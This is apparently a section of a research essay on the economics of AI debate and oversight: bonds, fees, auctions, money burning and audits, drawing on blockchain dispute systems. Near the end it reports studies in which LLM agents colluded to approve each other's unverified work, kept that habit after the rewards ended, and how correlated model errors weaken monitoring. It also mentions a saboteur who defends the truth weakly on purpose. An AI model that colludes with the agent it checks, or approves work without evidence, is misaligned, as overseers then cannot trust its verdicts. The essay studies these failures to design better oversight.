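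Even with a perfect judge, a tournament saves the defender money but doesn't save the judge time. A million false reports still need about a million matches, although many end when one side stops responding. This matters little when the judge is a computer program, but a person who can judge only 50 matches could not finish a tournament with 100 false answers unless most of the people submitting them gave up. The price of entry would therefore have to be high enough to keep most false answers out.

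The savings also depend on having many false answers to the same question, because a single bond on the true report then counts against all of them. A debater contesting 100 unrelated false claims needs 100 bonds, and winning one dispute doesn't settle the others.

Reusing winnings could reduce the money needed at the start. Lerner and Futoransky (2025), in *BATTLE for Bitcoin*, describe a protocol in which an honest participant first faces a few challengers, then uses the bonds it wins to face roughly twice as many in the next round. The starting budget stays the same however many challengers there are. This assumes that an honest participant wins every dispute, but the idea may still be useful with a fallible judge. Suppose Bob has enough money for n bonds of equal size, contests one dispute at a time and receives the loser's bond whenever he wins. Even against an opponent with unlimited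 money, the chance that he ever runs out is

((1 − q)/q)ⁿ.

In the running example, this is 25% if Bob starts with one bond and 0.1% if he starts with five. With a judge accuracy of 0.6, it is 13% with five bonds and about 2% with ten. The formula assumes that the judge's errors are independent and that Bob has no other costs, but it suggests that the right side needs only enough reserve to survive some bad luck, even if a rich opponent has far more. The rules must also keep the size of the bond fixed, or the opponent could raise it beyond what Bob can afford.

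Cooperation among honest participants is harder to achieve in AI debate than on Arbitrum. A saboteur who joins the honest side on Arbitrum can't defend a true report badly, because a computation has only one correct next step. In a debate about a medical study, where many next steps are possible, an attacker could volunteer to defend the truth and then make a weak case on purpose. Deciding who should get their bond back is difficult even when the dispute is about a computation. The Arbitrum Foundation wants to return bonds only to people who followed the honest strategy, but Alvarez and colleagues show that the record of a dispute with several levels doesn't always identify them. In the first version of BoLD, identifying them requires repeating part of the computation outside the blockchain.

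### Equal points

If every debater gets the same number of attention points and cannot buy more, their budgets are equal, as long as nobody can collect extra points by registering extra debaters. Debaters may still differ in how much they gain by winning and how hard their task is.

A point can still be worth more to one debater than to another. Suppose Alice and Bob each have 100 points and a hearing takes 20. Bob has twelve good challenges, so using 20 points on one means giving up another. Alice cares about only one dispute and has no other use for her points, so she will spend them even on a small chance of winning. Letting debaters exchange unused points for reward at a fixed rate would give Alice a reason to save hers.

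Bob also has too few points for his twelve challenges. A fair allocation would depend on how many false claims each debater might need to contest, which the developer may not know. Auctioning the hearings would increase Bob's disadvantage, because Alice could bid all 100 points on one dispute while Bob had to spread his across several.

### Spending caps

Another remedy is to limit how much either side can spend on one dispute. In an all-pay auction, a cap can increase total spending, as Che and Gale found in a model of political lobbying. Suppose again that winning is worth 100 to Alice and 50 to Bob, so that without a cap Alice wins three times in four and together they spend 37.5 on average. With a cap of 24, Bob can match Alice's highest bid and have an even chance of winning. That chance is worth 25 to him, so both bid 24 every time. Together they spend 48, and each wins half the time.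 A cap of 10 would reduce their total spending to 20, but their chances would still be even.

Vartiainen (2007), in *Comparing Complete Information All-Pay Auctions*, explains the finding by comparing two effects. A cap lowers spending by removing the highest bids, but it also makes the stronger side use up gains it would otherwise have kept, and the second effect can be larger. In a war of attrition where both sides quit at random times, Vartiainen finds that a cap only lowers spending, because it cuts off the longest fights and the stronger side has no gains left to lose.

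A cap helps the right side only if that side was weaker. The cap of 24 lowers Alice's chance of winning from 75% to 50%, which helps the truth if she is defending the false answer and hurts it if she is defending the true one. A cap can also stop the right side from doing work it needs to do. If Alice can invent a plausible claim in a minute and Bob needs an hour to find the mistake, limiting both to ten minutes would favor Alice.

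### Head starts

A head start favors the weaker side without stopping the stronger side from spending, so it may only make the stronger side spend more. Suppose the rules of the same all-pay auction add 20 to every bid Bob makes, including a bid of zero. Alice raises all her bids by 20, and Bob bids as before. She still wins 75% of the time, but now spends 45 on average instead of 25. Bob gains nothing until the head start exceeds 50, the point at which Alice's profit reaches zero. With a head start of 60, her chance of winning falls to 64%.

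Counting each unit of Bob's spending twice works better because it gives him an even chance straight away, but it doubles the two sides' total spending from 37.5 to 75.

Head starts help the defender more in the bidding war that Berger and colleagues studied. If the attacker had to bid ten times as much as the defender in every round, it would need 91 times the defender's budget to win, instead of 9.1 times. If this rule applied in only 20 of the 100 rounds, the attacker would need between 19 and 27 times the defender's budget.

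The developer can't easily decide who should get the head start, because the hearing is needed to find out which side is right. The developer could favor the side with less money, but a rich attacker could then act through a debater that appears to have very little.

### Pooled bonds and subsidies

A false claim may do a little harm to each of many people, none of whom would pay to contest it alone. Suppose it would cost each of 100 people 10, and challenging it requires a bond of 100. If the judge is right 80% of the time, a challenge is worth an average of 8 to each person, but whoever posts the bond loses an average of 20 of it. If all 100 split the bond equally, each loses an average of only 0.2 and still gains 8. This works only if enough of them contribute instead of waiting for others to pay.

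People with no stake in the claim might also contribute if they were paid for the risk. At an accuracy of q, they need to earn ((1 − q)/q) × b when they win to break even on a bond b. For a bond of 100, that is 25 at an accuracy of 0.8 and 67 at 0.6. Arbitrum's proposed reward for defenders, 1% of the money it confiscates, is far too small for disputes that a person decides. If a defender and an attacker each posted 555 ETH, the defender would earn 5.55 ETH by winning and would need a 99% chance of winning to break even. The reward makes sense for Arbitrum because honest defenders can be almost certain of the result, and many have their own money to protect. Arbitrum avoids giving defenders everything it confiscates because they might waste resources racing to make the same moves.

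Contributors can also support the wrong side, so a pool helps the correct side only if its contributors can judge the claim, or at least predict the verdict, better than chance. On Arbitrum, they can check the claim by repeating the computation. In a dispute over whether a study has a serious flaw, they might support the more persuasive debater instead.

A subsidy that lowers the price of every challenge has the same weakness, since it helps Alice as much as Bob. Paying only challengers who win is better. With a fee of 45 and a payment of 70 to each winning challenger, Bob makes an average profit of 11 before counting the prize, while Alice loses 11 on average even with the prize included. In the running example, any payment above about 33 allows a fee that deters Alice but not Bob, however much each unit of cost hurts Bob. If judge accuracy is 0.6, the payment must exceed 200. Bob also has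 to pay the fee of 45 up front, so the developer might have to lend it to him.

If nobody loses anything by making a false claim, Alice could make one through another debater and then collect a large reward for challenging it. The reward should therefore be no larger than what the author of a false claim forfeits. But a small reward gives debaters little reason to appeal when costs rise steeply. In *Accord*, the reward for a successful appeal grows by one juror's fee with each appeal, while the cost roughly doubles. By the third appeal, the reward is at most 4 and the appellant must pay 63, so only a party with a lot to gain from a different ruling would continue.

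Paying people to check claims is also less useful if one operator can collect several payments for the same work. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *One Node, Two Roles*, study rewards for independently checking Arbitrum's computations. Suppose a check costs c and registering one more identity costs d. If the total reward doesn't fall as more identities join, the system can support at most

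1 + 2d/c

independent operators with one identity each. Beyond that, an existing operator gains by registering again. With the default settings they tested, the limit was two. They could raise it to 29 by making each identity do more work of its own, or to 30 by reducing the total reward once too many identities joined. A developer who paid ten AI challengers to examine each claim could run into the same problem, and end up paying ten times for one model's opinion.

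## How much escalation wastes

When a debater gives up 50 attention points as a fee, the developer can give those points to someone else. If the debater instead has to run a computer for an hour on a puzzle that nobody needs solved, nobody else can use that hour of computing. Economists call a payment that someone else receives a *transfer*, and a payment that destroys something of value *money burning*. Only money burning is wasteful, though both can deter a debater equally well.

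A fee or bond that the developer subtracts from a debater's training reward is a transfer. Computing time that debaters spend in a war of attrition is wasted, as is the time other people spend waiting for the result. Work on an argument has some value if it turns up evidence that helps the judge, but it is wasted if it only cancels out the opponent's work.

### Two disputes and one slot

Suppose the challengers in two disputes compete for one hearing, which is worth between 0 and 100 to each of them, with all values equally likely. On average, the higher value is 67 and the lower is 33. In an auction where the winner pays the loser's bid, each challenger does best to bid its true value, so the challenger with the higher value wins the hearing and pays 33 on average. *Optimal Mechanisms* (Hartline, 2013) calculates this figure for a seller. In an all-pay auction or a war of attrition with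 these values, the two challengers would also spend a total of 33 on average.

| How the slot is filled | Average value of the hearing | Burnt | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bids in points | 67 | 0 | 67 |
| Bids in computing time | 67 | 33 | 33 |
| Bids in computing time, minimum 50 | 58 | 42 | 17 |
| Free lottery | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Bidding in computing time is worse than drawing lots, because it uses up computing time worth 33 to improve the choice by 17. A minimum bid of 50 would raise a seller's income from 33 to 42, but here nobody receives the bids, so it would increase the waste by the same amount. It would also leave the slot empty a quarter of the time.

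### When burning beats a lottery

In *Optimal Mechanism Design and Money Burning*, Hartline and Roughgarden work out when it is worth wasting resources to find out who values something most. They had computer networks in mind, where it is easier to slow users down or make them do pointless calculations than to charge them money.

If two challengers value a hearing at v₁ and v₂, with v₁ the higher, an auction leaves v₁ − v₂ and a lottery leaves (v₁ + v₂)/2. The auction is better only if v₁ is more than three times v₂. In the running example, a hearing is worth 80 to a right challenger and 20 to a wrong one, so an auction between them leaves 60 and a lottery leaves 50. If the judge were less than 75% accurate, the lottery would be better. The lottery is also much better when both challengers are right, because in an auction they would bid 80 each and burn everything they had to gain.

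More generally, the answer depends on how the values are spread. Let F(v) be the share of challengers with values below v, and f(v) the density at v. Hartline and Roughgarden show that giving the slot to a challenger with value v adds, on average,

(1 − F(v)) / f(v)

to what the challengers keep. The reason is that anyone with a higher value could pretend to have the value v, so the rules must leave all of them with at least as much profit as they would get by pretending. The more such challengers there are, the more profit they keep.

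For values spread evenly from 0 to 1, the formula gives 1 − v, which is largest for low values. The slot should therefore ideally go to the challenger with the lower value, but no system of payments can achieve this, because everyone would claim a low value. The best feasible rule is to ignore the values and draw lots. Drawing lots is also best whenever the hazard rate, f(v)/(1 − F(v)), rises with v, as it does for a bell curve. If the hazard rate falls with v, as it does when a few values are far above the rest, an auction is best.

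For example, suppose nine in ten challengers value a hearing at 10 and the rest value it at 1,000. With two challengers and one slot, the average value left after subtracting what they burn is 109 with a lottery and 178 with an auction. Now suppose a challenger can instead mark its dispute as urgent by burning slightly more than 5, and the judge draws lots between disputes with the same priority. Marking a dispute as urgent raises a low-value challenger's chance of a hearing from 45% to 95%, which is worth only 5 to it, so only high-value challengers do it. This system leaves 197, almost as much as the 198 that transfers would leave. Hartline and Roughgarden similarly find that when the hazard rate rises in some places and falls in others, the best rule allows only certain bids and breaks ties at random.

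A developer who doesn't know how the values are spread can combine the two methods. For two challengers, Hartline and Roughgarden suggest drawing lots two thirds of the time and holding an auction otherwise. On average, this leaves exactly two thirds of the higher value, whatever the two values are.

With many challengers, burning can waste much more value than transfers, but the gap grows slowly. For about a million challengers (2²⁰) and 64 slots, the proof of this result implies that a suitable money-burning rule always keeps at least a thirtieth of the value that transfers would preserve. A free lottery might keep only about 1/16,000 of that value.

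### What a verdict is worth to other people

These comparisons count a challenger's gain as a benefit, but in a zero-sum debate its opponent loses the same amount, so any net benefit of a hearing has to come from the verdict's effect on other people.

Suppose this benefit is S times the value that the challenger places on the hearing. In the example with evenly spread values, burning leaves 67 × S − 33 and a lottery leaves 50 × S, so burning is better if S is greater than 2. If the challengers' stakes are unrelated to the harm that an error would cause, burning has no advantage.

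Correct sorting is worth much more if it separates right challengers from wrong ones. Suppose one right and one wrong challenger compete for a slot, and an error does L of harm to other people. Hearing the right challenger prevents 0.8 × L of harm on average, while hearing the wrong one causes 0.2 × L. A lottery therefore gains 0.3 × L on average. An auction that the right challenger wins gains 0.8 × L but wastes 20, so it is better than the lottery if L is greater than 40. If L is 1,000, the auction gains 780 and the lottery gains 300.

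Even then, open bidding may waste more than necessary. In the earlier example of 50 slots and 100 challengers who are right, the challengers bid 4,000 in total, all of which would be wasted if they bid computing time. The developer could instead require a fixed stake just above 20, which keeps out challengers who are wrong, and draw 50 of the others at random. If only those 50 gave up their stakes, about 1,000 would be wasted, or nothing if the stakes were in points. The judge would correct the same 40 false claims in each case.

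### When both sides' information is correlated

If the two sides' estimates of the prize are unrelated, they give up the same amount on average in a war of attrition as in an all-pay auction. Krishna and Morgan show that if a high estimate on one side makes a high estimate on the other more likely, the war of attrition raises at least as much money on average as the all-pay auction. When debaters use up computing time instead of paying a seller, the war of attrition therefore wastes at least as much.

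In a war of attrition, unlike in an all-pay auction, how much a side spends depends partly on how long its opponent holds out. A side with a high estimate should expect its opponent to hold out longer, so a high estimate is less profitable than it would be in an all-pay auction. Since the two sides spend whatever they don't keep as profit, they spend more in a war of attrition.

The all-pay auction and the war of attrition can waste similar amounts. In one of Krishna and Morgan's examples, where the correlation is about 0.05 and the highest possible stake is 100, their formulas give total spending of 38 in the all-pay auction and 39 in the war of attrition. Either contest would leave about 31, compared with 53 for a free lottery. In a more extreme example, where the prize is worth the same to both sides but each has only part of the evidence about its value, total spending in the war of attrition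 equals the value of the whole prize on average.

The ranking holds only if the correlation is not too strong. Krishna and Morgan describe an example, due to Weber, in which both sides' estimates are between 0 and 1 or both between 1 and 2. A side with an estimate of 0.99 bids a lot because it is almost sure its estimate is the higher one, while a side with an estimate of 1.01 bids almost nothing because it is almost sure its estimate is the lower one.

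In cases like this, Chi and colleagues find that either contest can waste more than the other. When the lower-value side sometimes wins, an all-pay auction leaves no profit, but a war of attrition may still leave a high-value side some. A developer who used two copies of one AI model would therefore have to measure which contest wastes less.

Risk aversion could also reverse the ranking. Hörisch and Kirchkamp calculate that, for the costs in their experiment, it reduces spending more in a war of attrition than in an all-pay auction.

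### Making the loser pay

Courts can change how much litigants spend by changing who pays the legal fees. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (2000), in *Comparative Analysis of Litigation Systems*, model a lawsuit as an all-pay auction. Each side privately knows how much winning is worth to it and chooses how much to spend on lawyers. The court can't tell who is right before the trial, and it rules for the side that presents the better case. Both sides have access to equally good lawyers, so the side that spends more wins.

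Let β be the share of its own costs that the winner has to bear. The two sides then spend, on average,

(2/β) × ∫ v f(v) (1 − F(v)) dv.

With values spread evenly from 0 to 100, this is 33/β.

| Who pays | β | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| Each side pays its own costs (American rule) | 1 | 33 |
| The loser also pays a quarter of the winner's costs | 0.75 | 44 |
| The loser also pays half of the winner's costs | 0.5 | 67 |
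| The loser pays all costs (British rule) | 0 | no limit |
| The winner pays all costs | 1 | 33 |
| The winner also gives the loser a sum equal to the winner's own costs | 2 | 17 |

Reimbursing the winner encourages both sides to spend more, because each expects the other to pay if it wins. It also makes losing more expensive. When the loser pays half of the winner's costs, the two sides together spend 67, which equals the prize's average value to the winner. If the loser pays a larger share, the trial is a net loss for the two sides combined.

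Moving money in the other direction makes each trial cheaper, but more people then want one. Baye and colleagues predict that the American rule produces more trials than the British rule, with less spending on each. They knew of no evidence comparing spending per trial under different rules. Their prediction about the number of trials also assumes that both sides judge their chances correctly. Shavell had earlier shown that when both litigants are too optimistic, making the loser pay leads to more trials once a case has begun. If the loser pays, overconfident AI debaters might therefore have more hearings and spend more on each.

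A 1991 proposal associated with US Vice President Dan Quayle would have made the loser reimburse the winner's costs, up to the amount the loser had spent. Baye and colleagues find that average spending would be the same as under the American rule, but litigants with little at stake would spend less and those with a lot at stake would spend more.

### Bonds and refunds

A bond can also increase spending on arguments, because the side that loses the verdict also loses its bond. *All-Pay Auctions with Different Forfeits* (Kang and Unwin, 2020) studies an all-pay auction with an entry fee. The fee doesn't affect the bids if nobody gets it back, but if the winner does, as with a bond, everyone bids as though the prize were larger by the amount of the fee.

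In the earlier all-pay auction, arguing for the false answer costs 2.5 times as much as arguing for the true one. With a prize of 100, the right side wins 80% of the time and the two sides together spend 40. The table shows what happens if a challenger who is right pays a fee or posts a bond of 100.

| Rule | Total spending on arguments | Right side wins |
|---|---|---|
| Any fee that the right side still pays | 40 | 80% |
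| Only the challenger posts a bond | 30 | 90% |
| Both sides post bonds, and the developer keeps the loser's | 80 | 80% |
| Both sides post bonds, and the winner gets the loser's | 120 | 80% |

If both sides post bonds, they spend more without making the verdict more accurate. If only the challenger does, total spending falls, because the challenger still spends 20 on average while its opponent stays out more often and spends 10 instead of 20. A wrong side that knew its chances would concede instead of posting a bond, so nothing would be wasted. The totals of 80 and 120 therefore apply when the wrong side is overconfident or the rules don't let it concede.

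Refunding the loser can't restore computing time that a debater has already used. Kang and Unwin show that if losers pay only a fraction of their bids, the bidders together pay no more than in an ordinary all-pay auction. But they may use more resources, because they bid higher. With stakes spread evenly from 0 to 100, a full refund for the loser raises the total computing time the two sides use from 33 to 50. The debaters still bear 33 of this between them, and the developer bears the other 17.

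### Disputes with many rounds

A debate with several rounds or appeals gives the two sides more chances to spend. In *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) study how much the two sides spend in total as a share of the prize's value. Economists call this share *dissipation*.

In the simplest version of the model, each side's chance of winning a round equals its share of the total effort in that round. If both sides have the same stake, a single round wastes effort worth half of the prize. Working backwards from the last round gives the figures for longer contests.

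| Rule for winning | Average number of rounds | Share of the prize burnt | Chance that the loser of round one still wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 1 | 50% | none |
| Best of three | 2.3 | 64% | 12.5% |
| Best of five | 3.3 | 64% | 10% |
| First to lead by two | 2.5 | 63% | 9% |
| First to win two in a row | 2.5 | 68% | 25% |

Going from one round to three increases the waste, but going from three to five does not, because a side that falls behind has less reason to keep spending. With a prize of 100, each side spends 16 on the first round of a best-of-three contest. Winning the second round is then worth 75 to the leader but only 25 to its opponent, which would still have to win the third round, so the leader spends 14 on the second round and its opponent spends 5.

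Deng and colleagues trace this discouragement to rules under which the order of wins doesn't matter. A first-round win then counts as much as a last-round win, so an early lead persists. They prove that the contestants' total spending in such contests never comes close to the value of the prize, however long the contest is.

If a lead can disappear suddenly, both sides keep fighting. A contest wastes almost the entire prize if it requires a long enough run of consecutive wins, or a large lead in a score that sometimes resets to zero. An appeal system that started afresh after every ruling would resemble a contest with resets, and would probably waste more than a system that added up the votes of all the panels.

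Recursive debate can be more lopsided than any of the contests in the table. In the prime-counting debate, Bob must point to a false half in every round, and Alice is safe if he misses once. Deng and colleagues consider this kind of contest, in which a challenger must win K rounds before the defender wins one.

| Rounds the challenger must win | Share of the prize burnt | Challenger's chance of winning |
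|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 31% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 3% | 0.6% |

Low waste is a bad sign here because it comes from the challenger giving up before the contest has really begun. With thirty rounds, hardly anyone would challenge. The prime-counting debate avoids this because the rules settle each round, so a correct reply wins however much effort the opponent puts in. If a debater could win a round just by putting in more effort, a correct challenger might give up on a long recursive dispute even if it could find the error.

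### The cost of one dispute

Suppose a challenger correctly disputes a false claim in the running example. As before, arguing for the false answer costs 2.5 times as much as arguing for the true one. A hearing takes 30 minutes of the judge's time, at a cost of 1 per minute. The dispute also delays the claim by two days, which costs the people waiting for it 5 per day. The prize does not count as waste, because one debater's gain equals the other's loss.

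| How the challenger pays | Burnt fee | Debaters' work | Delay | Judge's time | Total waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee of 50 in points | 0 | 40 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Fee of 50 in computing time | 50 | 40 | 10 | 30 | 130 |
| Bond of 100 from the challenger only | 0 | 30 | 10 | 30 | 70 |
| Bonds of 100 from both sides | 0 | 80 | 10 | 30 | 120 |

With a fee in points, the hearing corrects the claim 80% of the time, so it is worth holding if the harm from the error would exceed 80/0.8 = 100. The threshold is 163 with a fee in computing time, 78 with a bond from the challenger and 150 with bonds from both sides. In all four cases, the debaters use at least as many resources as the judge. Making arguments shorter or easier to check could therefore save more than choosing a better fee.

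A war of attrition over whether to hold the hearing would waste more. With 80 at stake on each side, as in the earlier example, the debaters would spend 80 on average before the judge had read anything, and half the time no hearing would follow.

The figure of 30 for the judge's time is also too low if the judge has no free slots, because each hearing then displaces another and loses the good that the other would have done. If the displaced dispute was over a false claim, where an error means a loss of 1,000, the good lost is 800, ten times the total waste in the first row of the table.

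## Claims that nobody challenges

Costly escalation treats silence as agreement. If nobody challenges the claim that a software change doesn't affect billing, the claim is accepted and the judge never sees it.

When a debater doesn't challenge an assertion, the judge can't tell why. The assertion may be true, or the debater may have decided that reading the code would cost more than it could win. The debater may know that the assertion is false but expect the judge to rule the wrong way, or it may be unable to afford the bond. It may believe the assertion because it makes the same mistakes as its opponent, or the two may be cooperating.

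Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are false and challengers contest only false ones. If they contest 90, about 1% of the unchallenged claims are false. If they contest 50, about 5% are, and if they contest none, 10% are. A low number of challenges could therefore mean that debaters rarely make false claims, or that nobody is looking for them.

A better judge or a loan can help a challenger that knows a claim is false. Neither helps a challenger that hasn't checked.

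### The checking game

Suppose a challenger pays k to check a claim and earns R if it catches a falsehood. The claimant (the debater that made the claim) gains G from an uncaught falsehood, loses L from a caught one, and neither gains nor loses from a true claim. Assume for now that a check always reveals the truth and that the judge always upholds a justified challenge.

If the challenger always checked, the claimant would never lie, and checking would be a waste. If the challenger never checked, the claimant would always lie, and checking would pay. So neither can behave predictably. Let f be the share of claims that are false and a the share that the challenger checks. The challenger is willing to check some claims and skip others only if f × R = k, and the claimant is willing to mix true and false claims only if (1 − a) × G = a × L. Therefore

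f = k / R and a = G / (G + L).

With k = 1 and R = 50, 2% of claims are false. If G and L are both 100, the challenger checks half of all claims, so 1% of claims are false and go unnoticed.

Now suppose the developer raises the penalty L to 900. If the challenger kept checking half the claims, the claimant would stop lying. But the challenger would then find too few falsehoods to make checking worthwhile, so it would check less. The two sides balance again when the challenger checks 10% of claims and 2% of claims are false, because 2% is the rate at which checking breaks even.

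| Penalty for a caught falsehood | Claims checked | Claims that are false | Claims that are false and unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 2% | 1.0% |
| 400 | 20% | 2% | 1.6% |
| 900 | 10% | 2% | 1.8% |

The larger penalty saves checking effort, but more false claims get through. To make falsehoods rarer, the developer has to reduce the effort of checking or increase the reward. Charging for hearings makes falsehoods more common. In the running example, a challenger who is right gains 30 on average with a fee of 50, and 60 with a bond of 100. If a check takes effort equivalent to 1, the falsehood rate is 3.3% with the fee and 1.7% with the bond.

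This puzzle also appears in economic models of policing, where a harsher sentence leaves the crime rate unchanged. In *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) simulated citizens and inspectors who copy their more successful peers instead of working out an equilibrium. High penalties did suppress crime, as did penalties barely larger than the gain from crime, while intermediate ones worked worst. When inspectors were extremely rare, the size of the penalty made no difference. AI debaters also learn from past rewards, so a larger penalty might reduce falsehoods during training, but they don't learn by copying peers.

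### The verifier's dilemma

Blockchain developers call this problem the verifier's dilemma. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, explain it using the example of miners, who compete for rewards by adding transactions to the ledger. Miners are supposed to check one another's work without pay, but time spent checking puts them behind in competing for the next reward. Teutsch and Reitwießner attribute a July 2015 split in the Bitcoin network to this dilemma.

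Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, study systems like Arbitrum and prove that the game has no pure-strategy equilibrium (one in which nobody acts at random) unless checkers receive rewards from outside the game. *opML* (2024) reaches the same conclusion for a system that checks AI computations.

In Mamageishvili and Felten's model, a successful challenger receives the claimant's deposit. A larger deposit therefore makes falsehoods rarer, because it increases both the penalty for lying and the reward for checking. A checker also loses its own deposit if a falsehood goes unnoticed, which gives it another reason to check.

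Adding challengers makes false claims more common, because they split the reward and each can rely on the others to check. Suppose ten challengers split the reward of 50, with G and L both 100. Each checks about 7% of claims. The chance that at least one of them checks a given claim is still 50%, but the share of false claims rises from 2% to about 2.7%.

Arbitrum cites this research in its documentation. It doesn't pay people just for checking claims, and relies instead on people who want to protect their own money on the network. An AI debater has no such stake in the truth unless the developer gives it one.

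Honest mistakes raise a similar problem, because a challenger won't look for errors so rare that the expected reward doesn't cover the cost of checking. If only 0.1% of claims are wrong and a check costs 1, the reward for finding an error must be at least 1,000. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon that reaches the same conclusion about human reviewers, finding that it costs more to keep them vigilant as an AI system becomes more reliable. An organization might even prefer a less reliable system because its reviewers would stay alert. Bastani and Cachon favor systems that fail in predictable places, so that people know where to look.

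Rewarding people for challenging false claims doesn't work if nobody can find the error, however large the reward. *A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* (2025) proposes a system of bonds and challenges in which honesty is the best strategy, but this assumes that at least one participant can detect and demonstrate any error at a finite cost. Obfuscated arguments violate this assumption in practice.

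### When the reward goes back to the cheater

A successful challenger may earn much less than the stated reward. *Hollow Victory* (Lee, 2025) examines systems in which the first challenger to win a dispute takes most of the claimant's deposit. A cheating claimant can secretly use a second account as a challenger. When an honest challenger objects, the second account objects too, and the cheat makes sure that this account wins first. If the winner receives 90% of a deposit of 1,000, the cheat loses only 100 and the honest challenger gets nothing.

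A cheat without a second account can auction the right to win first. Honest challengers will bid almost the whole reward, since they get nothing if someone else wins. Lee assumes that their valuations of the reward differ by at most μ, and that the highest of n bidders pays the second-highest bid. On average, the winner keeps μ/(n + 1), and the cheat loses

(1 − α) × D + 2μ/(n + 1),

where D is the deposit and α is the share of it that goes to the winner. With a deposit of 1,000, an α of 0.9, five bidders and a μ of 60, the cheat loses 120 instead of 1,000. The winner keeps 10 of a reward worth about 900. Since each challenger has a one in five chance of winning, it can expect only 2, before paying for the check and for taking part. More bidders or a larger α would reduce the cheat's loss further.

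Destroying half of the deposit would ensure the cheat lost at least 500, but it would also halve the reward and so double the falsehood rate in the checking game. Lee proposes two other remedies. The system could hold the reward until every challenge to the claim is finished, then give priority to whoever objected first. Or challengers could submit sealed objections and reveal them together, so that a cheat can't see an objection and copy it. A cheat might still spot an early objection before the system records it, and even a sealed submission could reveal that someone plans to object.

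These attacks should be easier to prevent in AI debate if the developer runs all the debaters and controls the order of hearings. They would be harder to prevent in an open system where anyone could register a challenger.

### Mistakes that both debaters share

A debater that mistakenly believes a false claim thinks a challenge would be wrong. In the running example, it therefore values a hearing at about 20 instead of 80, so any price that keeps out wrong challengers also keeps it out, even though its challenge would be right. A price below 20 would admit it, but also the challengers of true claims. In an ordinary debate, the rules would at least require it to look for objections.

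The chance that two models accept the same false claim depends on how often each one errs and how much their errors overlap. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write it as

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' chances of accepting a false claim and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 1%. With a correlation of 0.36, they both accept 4.2%.

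Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on pairs of opposite statements. Up to 37% of the statements that both models in a pair accepted were false. Half of the test statements were false, so this figure does not estimate error rates in ordinary use. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 in one set of tests, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the models' judgments, that share rose slightly.

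More capable models may share more of their mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) both found this pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two responses 91–93% of the time on one benchmark. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By one statistical measure, the three judges provided as much information as 1.4 independent ones.

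Weaker models made more mistakes than the leading models, but they made different ones. Adding five weaker models to a group of six leading models raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. A developer could therefore use a weaker model to flag claims that two strong debaters agree on, even if it couldn't beat either of them in a debate.

Some shared errors can also be found without knowing the right answers. If two models both accept "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", they share at least one mistake. Gorbett and colleagues used such contradictions to prove that at least 11% of jointly accepted statements were false, where up to 37% actually were. The method misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

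### Debaters that cooperate

In a zero-sum debate, the two sides have nothing to gain by cooperating. Fees change this because the pair loses money at every hearing, and rewards and penalties can change it too. Suppose Alice and Bob each make a false claim. If both stay silent about the other's claim, each gains 100 (G). If they challenge each other, each loses 100 (L) for the false claim and earns 50 (R) for the challenge, a net loss of 50.

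*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) warns that debate's safety guarantees could fail if the debaters collude. The UK AI Security Institute lists as open problems how to prevent an AI system from colluding with its monitor and how to define independence between two AI systems.

Most of the evidence comes from AI agents that check each other's work rather than from debaters. In *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026), two agents each completed ten tasks and reviewed the other's work after each one. An agent was allowed to approve its partner's work only after reading a complete log, but the agents' messages were too short to hold one, so they should have rejected everything. However, the work was correct 87% of the time, and the agents were told that a rejection was wrong whenever the work was correct. Before any special training, copies of the open model Qwen3.6-27B learned to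 approve each other's work unseen, and both did so in 65% of rounds.

Luo and colleagues calculate that if the training reward depended on whether the work was correct, an extra penalty for approving bad work would have to exceed about 11 times the normal reward to stop agents from approving each other's work without the log that serves as evidence. With partners who are right 99% of the time, the penalty would have to exceed 196 times the normal reward. They instead rewarded agents for following the evidence, so that an approval without the log earned −1 and a rejection without it earned 0. After 192 training runs, mutual approval without the log fell to 1%, and the agents still did their own tasks about as well. The trained agents also usually resisted an untrained partner. This method requires a reliable way to confirm that the evidence arrived.

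Agents can keep the habit of approving each other's unverified work after the reward that created it stops. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, let pairs of agents form this habit in a similar game and then told them that the rewards had stopped. Three different models still approved unverified work in 56%, 100% and 97% of rounds. With rewards still running, a penalty for doing so had no significant effect. When one agent was replaced with a different model, the habit returned in 69 of 90 runs. Letting the agents send complete logs ended it at once. They then accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work, which suggests that making checks possible can work better than punishing agents for skipping them.

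These agents were not opponents, and much of their behavior came from misleading feedback rather than a secret agreement. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) is closer to debate because it gave competing agents a chance to collude. Both agents had to agree, so a single model that refused could block most alliances. A developer might therefore benefit from pairing each debater with several opponents.

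### Random audits

The judge can also hear some claims that nobody has challenged. If 2% of these are false, the chance that n random hearings include at least one false claim is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. This chance is 64% with 50 hearings and reaches 95% with 149. If 0.2% are false, reaching 95% would take about 1,500 hearings.

The figure of 149 assumes a judge who makes no mistakes. A judge who is right 80% of the time would reject 2 or 3 of the roughly 3 false claims heard, but also about 29 true ones. This judge would reject 20% of claims if all were true and 21.2% if 2% were false. Distinguishing these two rates with a 5% risk of error in each direction would take about 12,000 hearings.

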